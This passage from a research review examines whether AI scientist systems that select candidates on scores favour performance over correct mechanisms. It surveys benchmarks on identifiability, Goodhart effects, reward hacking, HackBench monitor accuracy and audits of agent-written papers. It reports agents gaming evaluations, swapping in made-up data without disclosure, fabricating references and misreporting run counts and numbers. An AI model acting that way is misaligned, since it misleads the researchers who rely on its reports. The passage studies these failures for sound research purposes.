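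The 15 failures are better evidence of a fault in the grading than in the models. They aren't quite independent, because the same models recur and the two worlds share their physics. The rubric for "fractional" also described the decay wrongly, which could account for some failures by itself. Failing these rubrics also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has the wrong mechanism. A power law and the fractional operator agree under every intervention available to the agent, so it is debatable whether they are different mechanisms or two descriptions of the same one.

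The remaining failures are harder to excuse because the agents could have collected the data they needed. Five of nine accurate combinations failed where the default experiment was enough to settle the whole rubric. In three other worlds, an agent had to choose a different experiment to settle it, and 14 of 22 accurate combinations failed. One of these worlds has an extra dimension. Only 5 of the 65 experiments that Shetty and Braga-Neto tried could measure its size, and all six accurate combinations failed there. A more recent benchmark, *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), avoids the grading problem by accepting any mechanism that gives the same observable predictions under the allowed interventions. Even so, the best of its twelve models, GPT-6-Astra, scored only 19% for correct laws.

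### Forty-six patients

Invented worlds can supply unlimited data, but in medicine there may be too little. Yang, Karakioulaki and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided ODE Discovery and Parameter Inference from Small-Cohort Aggregate Data*, used language models to write differential equations for recessive dystrophic epidermolysis bullosa, a rare and severe skin disease. They had 231 observations of 46 patients, 16 of whom had only two visits. The equations describe four quantities: albumin (a blood protein), a marker of inflammation, haemoglobin, and body mass index relative to healthy people of the same age and sex.

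The AgentODE paper compares its own system, which sees only summary statistics for the whole group, with an adapted version of an earlier method, LLM-SR, which fits each patient's measurements directly. LLM-SR had the lower error, 0.532 against 0.644, but its equation sets the rate of change of BMI to zero, so nothing that happens to a patient in its model can change their BMI. A reduced version of AgentODE also had a slightly lower error than the full one, 0.628, but in its equations higher albumin, usually a sign of good nutrition, lowers BMI.

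The sensitivity matrix helps explain why the error is a poor guide here. LLM-SR's equations have twelve parameters, which it fits separately for each patient. A patient with two visits supplies at most eight numbers, so the matrix has at most eight rows and therefore rank at most eight. At least four combinations of parameters are then free to take any value. Because there were so few patients, Yang and colleagues also held out no data and reported errors on the same observations they had used for fitting.

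Yang and colleagues prefer AgentODE's model because it resembles one that specialists had developed independently. In both, inflammation worsens the other quantities and one quantity holds inflammation down, but that quantity is BMI in the specialists' model and albumin in AgentODE's. If a treatment raised albumin while BMI stayed the same, only AgentODE's equations would predict a direct fall in inflammation. Yang and colleagues write that "no unique solution exists" for this kind of description, and their data can't show which of the two models a doctor should believe.

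### Can simplicity or prior knowledge decide?

Scientists rarely treat all models that fit the data as equally likely, because they prefer simple ones and know things that are not in the dataset. One could argue that an AI scientist system trained on much of the scientific literature will usually pick the right model on the same grounds.

Simplicity alone doesn't reliably identify the right mechanism. The values k = 2, q = 3 and k = 1, q = 6 belong to the same formula, so neither is simpler. For the enzyme, the straight line was simpler than the true relationship. Casolo and colleagues studied a common simplicity assumption, that most variables don't affect one another. They studied it in linear systems, where each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of all the variables. Earlier work had shown that a single perfect recording identifies almost every such system, but this holds only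 if nearly all the weights are nonzero.

A small case shows what goes wrong. Suppose x₂ and x₃ never change, both equal 1, and x₁ grows at the rate ax₂ + bx₃. The recording reveals only that a + b is, say, 2. Perhaps x₂ does all the work (a = 2, b = 0) or perhaps x₃ does (a = 0, b = 2), and the two answers are equally sparse. In a random system of n variables where each weight is zero with probability p, the chance that at least two variables never change is

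1 − (1 − pⁿ)ⁿ − npⁿ(1 − pⁿ)ⁿ⁻¹,

and any such system is unidentifiable from a single recording. For five variables and p = 0.8, this comes to 53%.

Casolo and colleagues also ran two standard fitting methods that favour sparse solutions and kept only the fits that reproduced the data well. The recovered pattern of connections was generally less accurate for sparser systems. One method did better on very small, very sparse systems because it tends to set weights to zero, which happened to match the true system. These results are for noise-free linear systems, each recorded once. An experimenter who can choose new starting values can always identify a linear system. In the small case, starting with x₃ at 2 would separate a from b.

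Prior knowledge is more useful, provided that it concerns what the data leave open. Examples are a known charge and the fact that an intravenous dose reaches the bloodstream in full. The claim about mechanism then depends on that knowledge as well as on the fit, so it is only as secure as the knowledge. For the skin disease, knowledge of nutrition was enough to reject a model in which albumin lowers BMI, but not to decide whether albumin or BMI is protective, because clinicians don't yet know how the two interact.

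### How often is identifiability the obstacle?

A second reply is that unidentifiable systems are rare. The best evidence for this comes from Shetty and Braga-Neto themselves, who applied their code to ODEBench, a collection of 63 systems of differential equations. Of the 62 systems with constants to find, 60 were identifiable from the first recording. One exception was an electrical circuit whose three constants enter the equations only through two combinations, so no starting value could separate them. The other was a model of a harvested population, which became identifiable with one additional starting value.

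This setting is favourable because the recordings were free of noise and included every variable along with its rate of change. The check also assumed the correct form of the equations and examined only their constants. An agent has to find the form as well. *LLM-ACES* (2026), which describes an agent that chooses experiments where its candidate equations make different predictions, notes that equations with different structures can be indistinguishable over the region the data cover.

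Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Unsatz*, tested the harder task. Their agents investigate 80 simulated systems, buy experiments from a limited budget and must write the whole model, including any hidden variables. The hidden tests use conditions outside the normal range, interventions and much longer runs. Nine language models made 720 attempts and failed 490 times. For each failure, Ji and colleagues fitted the true equations, with their coefficients unknown, to the data that the agent had bought:

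| Result of fitting the true equations | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests from random starting coefficients | 268 (55%) |
| Passed only when the fit started from the true coefficients | 180 (37%) |
| The data did not determine the coefficients | 42 (9%) |

In at least 91% of the failures, then, the agent already had enough data to determine the coefficients of the right model. Ji and colleagues only included systems that could be resolved within the budget, so the remaining 9% is not an estimate of how often data are insufficient in science generally. The result does show that current agents often miss a mechanism that their data could have supported.

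Models that passed did not necessarily have the same structure as the true equations either. Of the 230 that passed, 224 contained different terms and 25 had a different number of hidden variables. Some of these may be exact rewritings of the true equations. Others are presumably close approximations, since a model of a deterministic system passes if its error stays below a tenth of the system's variation.

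Identifiability therefore explains only the smaller part of the gap between fit and mechanism in these benchmarks. The agents' choices explain much of the rest. Ji and colleagues found 48 attempts in which an agent replaced a model with one that was fitted to the same data but predicted worse. In 35 of these attempts, the replacement had the lower training error.

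## How selecting on a score favours performance

An agent that swaps its model for one with a lower training error but worse predictions is selecting on a score. AI scientist systems do the same on a larger scale when they choose which program to develop or which result to write up. The argument that this favours performance over mechanism has four premises:

1. The system keeps candidates according to their scores.
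2. The score depends on a candidate's outputs, not on its structure.
3. Many candidates with the wrong structure score as well as the right one.
4. The wrong ones are often easier to reach.

If all four are true, a longer search should raise the score faster than it raises mechanistic validity. This would hold even if the language model weren't trying to deceive anyone.

### The premises and the objections to them

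Some agents are designed almost exactly as the first premise describes. *MARS* (2026) defines its agent's goal as finding the solution that scores best on hidden test data. The agent can't see those data, so it maximises the same metric on validation data as a proxy. Following the score is also hard to beat. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, and a simple greedy hill-climber performs nearly as well as the best tree search.

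However, some systems select on more than a score. The AI Scientist's judge model also uses plots and training curves, and people decide which of Co-Scientist's hypotheses to test in the laboratory. Selection also matters less if the underlying model mostly proposes reasonable mechanisms, because even crude selection will then mostly return reasonable ones. As Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a critic or ranker can only reorder the samples that the model has produced.

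*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second premise, from a loop in which one agent writes test tasks for others. Harder tasks count as better, so the loop favours versions on which the other agents score low. In one run without human guidance, the other agents scored 100 on each of the first three versions. A judge model that inspected the tasks failed the first version on all five of its quality criteria and the third on two. Leaked answers in the task files produce the same perfect score as a task that is too easy. In another run, the version with the lowest score so far failed the judge's feasibility check, and a loop that selected on score alone would have built on it.

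A scorer can test structure, though, by checking predictions about what happens under an intervention, as Xie and colleagues' test does, or by running hidden tests outside the normal range. The second premise therefore describes common scorers, not all scorers. But someone has to know which interventions would separate the candidates, and when the mechanism is unknown, there is no reference answer to score against. People can also get the reference answer wrong, as they did for the "fractional" world.

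How well the third premise holds depends on the data. Breiman's regressions, which fit almost equally well, support it, and so do the simulated systems in which almost every passing model contained different terms from the true equations. The premise is strongest when all the data come from one regime, because an experimenter who can vary the conditions freely will eliminate many of the rival models.

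The fourth premise has the least direct evidence. A search that tries simple formulas first will reach the straight line for the enzyme before the formula that levels off. But a language model that knows the data come from an enzyme will probably propose the levelling-off formula early, because it is standard in biochemistry textbooks. When the mechanism is new, familiarity with known formulas may instead make the right structure harder to reach. Bisht and colleagues found that twelve models from four providers tended to converge on similar hypotheses in two natural-science domains. Similar hypotheses aren't necessarily wrong, but if they are, switching to another model may not help.

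### Goodhart's law and the best of a hundred

Suppose a system tries 100 equally good candidates whose scores differ only through random noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the best score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The figure is 1.5 for the best of 10, 3.2 for the best of 1,000 and 3.9 for the best of 10,000. For example, if 100 classifiers were each right 80% of the time and each was tested on its own sample of 1,000 cases, the best would appear to be about 83% accurate.

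Real candidates differ in quality. Suppose validity could be expressed as a number, and the score is that number plus an independent error with the same spread. On average, half of a candidate's lead over the mean score then comes from higher validity. Measured in standard deviations of validity, the best-scoring of 100 candidates is about 3.5 above the mean in score and 1.8 above it in validity. For the best of 10,000, the leads are about 5.4 and 2.7. Validity rises only half as fast as the score, but it does rise, so selecting on a partly right score is still much better than picking at random.

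Optimising a measure can also harm the real goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. They distinguish a weak form, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur (the tail of the discrepancy). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a third, benign case, in which extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme discrepancies and optimisation stays useful.

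A bug that gives a candidate a perfect score is a rare but very large discrepancy. If one candidate in 1,000 has such a bug, the chance that a search includes at least one is 1% with 10 candidates, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000. No candidate without the bug can beat a perfect score, so the longer searches usually end by selecting one that has it.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the result depends on how the goal and the discrepancy are related, as well as on the tail. In one of its examples, large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low, so pushing the measure up drives the expected goal towards zero, and this happens faster when the tail is lighter. The corresponding pattern in AI scientist systems would be that the candidates with the most inflated scores also tend to have the worst mechanisms. Whether they do probably varies by task.

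### Honest proxies, overfitting and reward hacking

An agent that has to report a low error on the enzyme data could do so without finding the mechanism in at least three ways:

- It could fit the straight line. This is honest optimisation of a proxy.
- It could fit a complicated curve that passes exactly through five noisy points and misses the next five. This is overfitting.
- It could write a false error figure into the results file. This is reward hacking: raising a score by exploiting a flaw in how it is computed, without doing the intended task.

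Testing on new data from the same range will show the flaw in the complicated curve, and using a scorer that the agent can't alter will expose the false figure, but neither check will show the flaw in the straight line.

Researchers draw these boundaries differently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into exploiting a flawed score and exploiting gaps in the environment, such as software bugs, and calls the boundary fuzzy. The first category covers behaviour that obeys the scoring rules but misses the underlying goal, so it could include the straight line. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking in programming as the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests, which ordinary overfitting would also widen. Rates of "hacking" from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

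**How much is noise?** Earlier research agents got worse when they searched for longer, and their developers blamed overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on 30 Kaggle competitions, which are public machine-learning contests. When agents scored their own work on data splits they had chosen, their mean leaderboard position was the 57th percentile after 24 hours and the 56th after 72 hours. When the team fixed the split, hid the labels and scored every candidate outside the agent's environment, the mean was the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours.

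Choosing the final entry on untouched data made little difference. It would have helped if the agents had been memorising the data that guided the search, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noise, such as lucky splits. They also saw evaluation bugs that gave perfect validation scores and ended further progress.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a long search need not overfit the score it selects on. Agents worked on eight datasets, from census records to image generation, for up to several hundred rounds. They saw only a validation score, yet performance on a separate holdout set tracked it throughout. The researchers propose that this happens because successful strategies are short. A fresh agent given the training data and a 32-token summary (a token is a word or part of one)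 came within 5% of the original agent's performance, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

The mathematics explains why short descriptions help. Suppose that the final model can depend on the validation data only through one of M possible messages, fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the validation score of the model that each message produces is then within

√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

of its true value, where n is the number of validation examples and scores run from 0 to 1. In one version of the experiment, the agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best. With 50 attempts, there are about 14 million possible histories leading up to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, this widens the margin only from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh, because M enters through its logarithm.

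Bertran and colleagues also made the agents overfit by giving them the validation examples themselves and telling them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". The validation result was then more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that agents selecting on a score mostly collect noise, but not against the rest of the argument, because the holdout data came from the same distribution as the validation data. The straight line would also have passed, and its description, "fit a straight line through the origin", is well under 32 tokens.

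Lu and colleagues also report that their automated reviewer rated The AI Scientist's papers higher when the system's experimental search had more computing power. This supports the claim that more search raises the score, but the ratings can't establish that the papers' explanations improved at the same rate.

### Why scores get chosen

Fit is quick to check. Bisht and colleagues compare how hard it is to find out that a result is wrong in different fields. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts a result or returns a detailed error within seconds. In materials science, a quantum-mechanical simulation takes hours and returns only a proxy for whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and someone still has to interpret the result. At one synthesis a month, the 700 experiments that Karpathy's agent ran in two days would take 58 years.

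Bisht and colleagues argue that this affects which problems people give to AI. They call the error the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who tried to manage the Vietnam War through statistics. People who commit it first measure what is easy to measure, then disregard what they can't quantify, then presume that it is unimportant, and finally declare that it doesn't exist.

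Their main example is the search for solid electrolytes for batteries. A good electrolyte must conduct ions well, remain stable where it touches the electrodes, and be practical to manufacture. MatterGen can generate candidate materials to target whatever property its user specifies. If the user specifies conductivity because it is easy to compute, a high score does not show whether conductivity was the bottleneck.

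*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), an analysis of 41.3 million papers, provides evidence that AI already narrows research. AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics studied and 22% less engagement between scientists, and AI-assisted work moved towards the areas with the most data. Scientists who used AI still published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations.

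This is only indirect evidence for the selection argument. The analysis spans several eras of AI, so much of it concerns older tools rather than AI scientist systems, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from others in many ways. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited, depending on how researchers adopt it. Both findings could be true, since individual papers can become more novel while the field covers less ground. The narrower choice of questions suggests that researchers with AI tools favour problems that already have plenty of data, for which a score is usually easy to construct, but it doesn't make the answers mechanistically wrong.

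### Four pitfalls in two AI scientist systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested the effects of selection inside complete AI scientist systems. They examined Agent Laboratory, which carries out a research project from literature review to report, and the 2025 version of The AI Scientist, with OpenAI's o3-mini writing the code. They invented a task so that the language models could not have seen it in training. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether it is accepted. They designed a separate experiment for each of four pitfalls.

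To test whether AI scientist systems choose easy benchmarks, each system was asked to pick four of twenty datasets. The datasets had meaningless names and appeared in random order, but the prompt listed the best previous result on each, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist favoured easy datasets when it could see previous results. The easiest of five difficulty levels then made up 47.1% of its choices, compared with 18.0% when it could not see them.

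**Training on test data.** Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method that didn't use those labels would be expected to reach at most 80% or 70% accuracy. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used them. Neither The AI Scientist nor Agent Laboratory did so in twenty runs each. But The AI Scientist scored between 97% and 100% in four runs because it had replaced the supplied data with a sample of it or with made-up data, and its papers sometimes did not disclose this. Agent Laboratory made similar undisclosed substitutions in two runs, with little effect on accuracy. According to its logs, it did so for faster training or prototyping.

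Luo and colleagues found that AI scientist systems made arbitrary choices about which accuracy measures to report, but found no evidence of deliberate misuse. The systems could use two equally reasonable measures, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many colours. Mislabelled test items lowered the score on one measure relative to the other. When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which it gave the lower score. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist often reported both, but in 30–60% of runs, depending on the condition, it substituted its own measures for both.

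**Selecting on test results.** For this experiment they collected sets of five candidate results from the systems' own projects, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data alike. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. A selector that followed proper practice would ignore the test scores and choose as before. Over 200 trials per condition, the systems chose as follows:

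| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist's judge had the plan, the code and all the results, yet changing the test scores alone redirected most of its choices. This weakens the objection that judge models base their choices on much more than a score.

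The harm to any one paper may still be small. The best score among five equally good candidates is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. With the 10,000 test items used here and an accuracy near 80%, that is at most about half a percentage point. With 100 test items, it could be nearly five points. A system that tries hundreds of candidates would inflate the result further.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a judge model could detect the four pitfalls. They assembled 200 projects for each pitfall, half with it and half without. The judge was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when also given the traces and code. With this extra material, it caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If only one project in ten were flawed, fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. The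 researchers planted some of the flaws by hand, and flaws that arise naturally may be easier or harder to find.

Two systems are a small sample, and both are now old. Later audits of other systems used different methods, so they don't show how newer systems would do in these four experiments. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes using auditing agents on output from Kosmos and a general coding agent. The coding agent's final report had dropped a warning that the same validation data had been used to both select and evaluate the model, and all three auditors missed this.

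### How often agents hack, and how well monitors notice

Li and colleagues built HackBench to measure how well language models can find reward hacking in a trace. It contains 169 traces from 13 machine-learning research tasks, all with at least one hack. In 41 the hack occurred naturally. In the other 128 a language model had inserted it into an honest trace, and other models and people checked the result. The hacks fall into eight kinds:

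- fabricating results
- altering the code that computes the score
- using held-out data for training or selection
- leaving out unfavourable results
- substituting an easier dataset, model or evaluation
- submitting trivial or recycled work
- exploiting known properties of the test data
- exploiting what the scoring function happens to measure

The selection on test results that Luo and colleagues found would count as a hack under this list. But the developers' scaffold had given the judge the test scores, so it is odd to blame the agent.

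A typical trace has 264 commands, of which only one is part of a hack. The monitor has to identify the exact commands that make up the hack. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average F1 score of 65 out of 100, and GLM-5.2 did worst, with 32. F1 combines the share of flagged commands that are really hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flags. Since every trace contains a hack, these scores don't measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag commands in a trace without one.

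HackBench also can't show how common hacking is, because Li and colleagues selected its traces for hacking. They noted that agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited it, so they had to insert most of the examples. Other recent evidence suggests that hacking is uncommon in some settings. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports five pilot runs in which agents gamed the evaluation. Three auditing models from different companies each recognised all five cases, but when they examined 40 of the main runs, they flagged none. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no significant reward hacking in its two case studies.

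The most surprising counter-evidence comes from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which one agent rewrote another's code in a loop. The loop tested each rewrite on a set of research tasks and kept it only if its average score beat the previous best. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. One might expect the agents it kept to be better at gaming scores.

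The team checked this by having the agents speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. This kind of task had played no part in the selection. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran on its own. The team then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a kernel as a hack if it had been more than 2% faster on its own but crashed in the training program or kept less than half of its speedup there. The hack rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for one midway through the run and 32% for the last. It was also 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years.

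The comparison covers 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so the fall is from 21 cases to 12, in a single lineage. The definition is also broad, because a kernel can be faster on its own but lose the advantage inside a larger program, which would be optimising a proxy without cheating. This makes the result more relevant to the selection argument, since the later agents' gains carried over to real use more often.

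A likely reason is that the loop graded agents on private data they never saw, rather than on the score they saw while working on a task. An agent that improved only the visible score would have gained nothing. Selection on a score can therefore favour work that holds up elsewhere, provided the score tests for this. The grading still measured performance, so it did not directly reward correct explanations.

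Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites lowered the rate. The last agent's prompts remind the model that it will be scored on hidden data and tell it to prefer solutions that generalise, which may have helped. The agent also acquired a rule meant to stop it from picking solutions that scored well by luck, but when the team replayed the rule on the agent's runs, they found that the rule had not changed any choices.

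## What paper reviews and integrity checks detect

Many AI scientist systems finish by writing a paper, which a person or a judge model then scores, either from the manuscript alone or with the code and logs as well. In an integrity check, the reviewer tests whether the paper truthfully reports what the system did, including whether its numbers match the output files and its described method matches the code. In a quality review, the reviewer judges whether the work is sound, original and important enough to publish. Whether the paper identifies the right mechanism is a separate question.

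A paper about the straight line fitted to the enzyme data could pass both paper review and an integrity check, since quick estimates at low concentrations might be worth publishing and every number could match the code. A paper with the right formula could still fail the integrity check if it reported ten repeat runs when there were only nine.

### The AI Scientist's reviewer and its workshop paper

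The AI Scientist's automated reviewer combines five model-written reviews into one decision to accept or reject. To validate it, Yamada and colleagues ran it on human-written submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its decisions. They tested it on papers from 2017–2024, whose decisions the model might have seen in training, and on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. They compared the results with a 2021 experiment in which the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers independently.

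| | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers that it accepts | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers that it rejects | 52% | 17% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a reviewer's accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers. By that measure the automated reviewer is about as good as people, but it errs towards acceptance. It accepts about half of the papers that people rejected, whereas human reviewers reject many papers that another committee would accept. The main ICLR conference accepted 32% of submissions in 2025. With the error rates in the last column, the automated reviewer would have accepted about 62%, and more than half of those would have been papers that people rejected.

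Human decisions are an unreliable standard too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* notes that in the NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021, the two committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Agreement with such decisions also doesn't show that a reviewer can recognise a correct explanation. The validation used papers written by people, who have probably run most of the experiments in a polished paper, so a reviewer can do fairly well by judging the writing. This works less well for papers by a language model, which can write just as smoothly about an experiment that failed.

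Yamada and colleagues also submitted three manuscripts to an ICLR 2025 workshop on deep learning ideas that had not worked as hoped. They chose the three based on whether the idea suited the workshop, the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and the formatting was right. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One manuscript, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two did not score high enough to be accepted.

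The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, at least one of three average papers would be accepted 97% of the time, so the result is evidence of little more than the system's ability to write an ordinary workshop paper. Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. The accepted paper also shows what reviewers can miss, since the team found the 57% overlap between training and test data in its code.

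According to Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, Beel and colleagues independently evaluated the original system in 2025 and found manuscripts with hallucinated numbers and with conclusions that their experiments did not support. The models have since changed so much that this evaluation is mainly of historical interest, but later audits have found both problems in newer systems.

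### Reviewers who can see the code

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of the manuscript alone with reviews that also covered the code and logs. Three commercial coding agents, using a light scaffold called ResearchArena, each made three attempts at each of 13 computer science topics and wrote 117 papers in total.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated tool that is given only the manuscript, scored every paper from 0 to 10. It barely separated good papers from bad. A sample of 100 accepted ICLR papers averaged 5.59 and 100 rejected ones averaged 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 points in the human reviewers' scores. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, but given that small gap, the score is little evidence that they match a typical human submission. Zhang and colleagues also read the tool's reviews and classed each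 as favourable or not. The reviews were favourable for 52% of the papers that human reviewers had rejected, the same error rate as the AI Scientist's reviewer had on 2025 papers.

The three agents then reviewed all 117 papers with read-only access to the files, and Zhang and colleagues inspected every paper themselves.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
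| Mean score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that don't match their own files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

An underpowered experiment is too small to support its conclusion, for example because it uses one dataset or one random seed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the papers was good enough for a top conference.

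Seeing the code does not fully explain the fall in scores, because the second round also used different reviewers and guidelines. The human-written papers did not go through that round, and their scores might have fallen too. The mismatches are firmer evidence, because checking a reported number against the results file does not depend on a reviewer's judgement.

Codex's papers show that integrity doesn't guarantee quality. Only 5% of them were inconsistent with their files, but 41% were underpowered, often because Codex had presented the work as a pilot study. Faster hardware didn't help, as Codex's average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when Zhang and colleagues used it to rerun the eight topics that needed graphics processors.

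*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) argues that reviewers should look at the code before the manuscript. Authors control the manuscript and can leave out failed experiments or play up favourable settings, and good writing can make up for weak evidence. The usual objection is that reviewing code takes too much work. Someone has to rebuild the software environment, run the code and often debug it, and many conferences can't find enough people to do this.

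Agents might do the checking instead, and a large experiment in late 2026 tested how well. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues gave 936 agents, run by 35 human laboratories, a shared preprint server for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly on small language models, and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. In the last week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for about four cents each. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the experiment in detail.

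The journal's text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions openly discussed the limitation. The editor could therefore infer almost nothing from an objection about whether the draft still had the flaw. When a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data, 77 of 156 major criticisms and 24 of 120 minor ones overturned the paper's headline conclusion. The referees had raised many worthwhile doubts, but finding out which were right required running the code.

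During an outage that stopped the referees, the agent editor read the code of three queued submissions and within 15 minutes found that each had a serious mismatch between its code and its claims. One program's verifier looked up the answer key. Another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. A third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Luo and colleagues had found a similar but weaker effect. Their judge model did no better than chance until it could see the traces and code.

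The same study compared 202 agent papers with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models, which weren't told who had written each paper, rated the agent papers about two points higher out of ten for both rigour and the calibration of their claims, but 0.39 points lower for novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) took its headline from the novelty result. All these ratings are somewhat suspect because the Gemini models were given only the text, and all 21 text-only judge configurations the researchers tested had failed a simple check involving papers with scrambled words. The agent papers scored higher overall, but this advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results.

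This society is partial evidence against the idea that AI scientists always chase performance. In the largest research thread, on how models can keep learning without forgetting, only 11% of the agents' studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 76% of human conference papers on the same topic. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem instead. Across all topics, fewer than a quarter of the agents' studies reported support for their main hypothesis. After the society began giving negative results the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often. The agents' choice of work seems to have depended on what earned credit. When experimenters showed agents one another's scores, the agents crowded around an early leader.

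### One hundred and thirty-five follow-up papers

An outside reviewer can't easily say what a good answer to an open question should contain. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore asked ten scientists to propose follow-up studies to their own papers and to set out what a successful paper on each would have to establish. Nearly all the scientists had ties to US national laboratories, and they proposed 15 studies in fields from plasma physics to quantum computing. Nine agents then attempted all 15, with internet access, the full list of requirements and no time limit.

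A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, graded each of the 135 submissions four times on three conditions:

- Integrity, which covered such matters as whether the results could be traced to the logs.
- Completeness, meaning that the paper came with all the required files and records.
- Sufficiency, meaning that the work met the scientist's own conditions for success.

Only 21 submissions passed the integrity check. GPT-6-Astra wrote 11 of them, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote 6, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4. One submission was complete, and none met all of the scientist's conditions.

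To pass, a submission had to satisfy every criterion, including an average of about 18 for integrity. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each of 18 independent criteria would pass all of them only 15% of the time. Submissions failed about 20% of the individual integrity criteria. If meeting 90% of the criteria had been enough, GPT-6-Astra would have met the scientist's conditions for success on four of its 15 papers. The agents therefore came closer to the standard than they would seem to from a score of zero, though 83 of the 135 papers missed a scientific target that the scientist had named.

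Lee and colleagues examined the traces of 64 submissions to see why they had failed. In 58, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs and gave it the faulty schedule instead of the original plan, so the program reported 41 out of 41 runs complete. An agent that relies on a score it produced itself can make this error without intending to cheat.

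Lee and colleagues call the submissions that failed the integrity check "not honest". Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined the failures more closely, and their results suggest a different description. Almost none of the failed criteria involved hard-coded results, where the code contains the answer instead of computing it. Much more often, the paper described something slightly different from what the agent had done, such as reporting 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320.

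Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of the 53 reported results that lacked proper support, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six had no source in the files. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way. One paper, for instance, reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but in the files that score belonged to the baseline.

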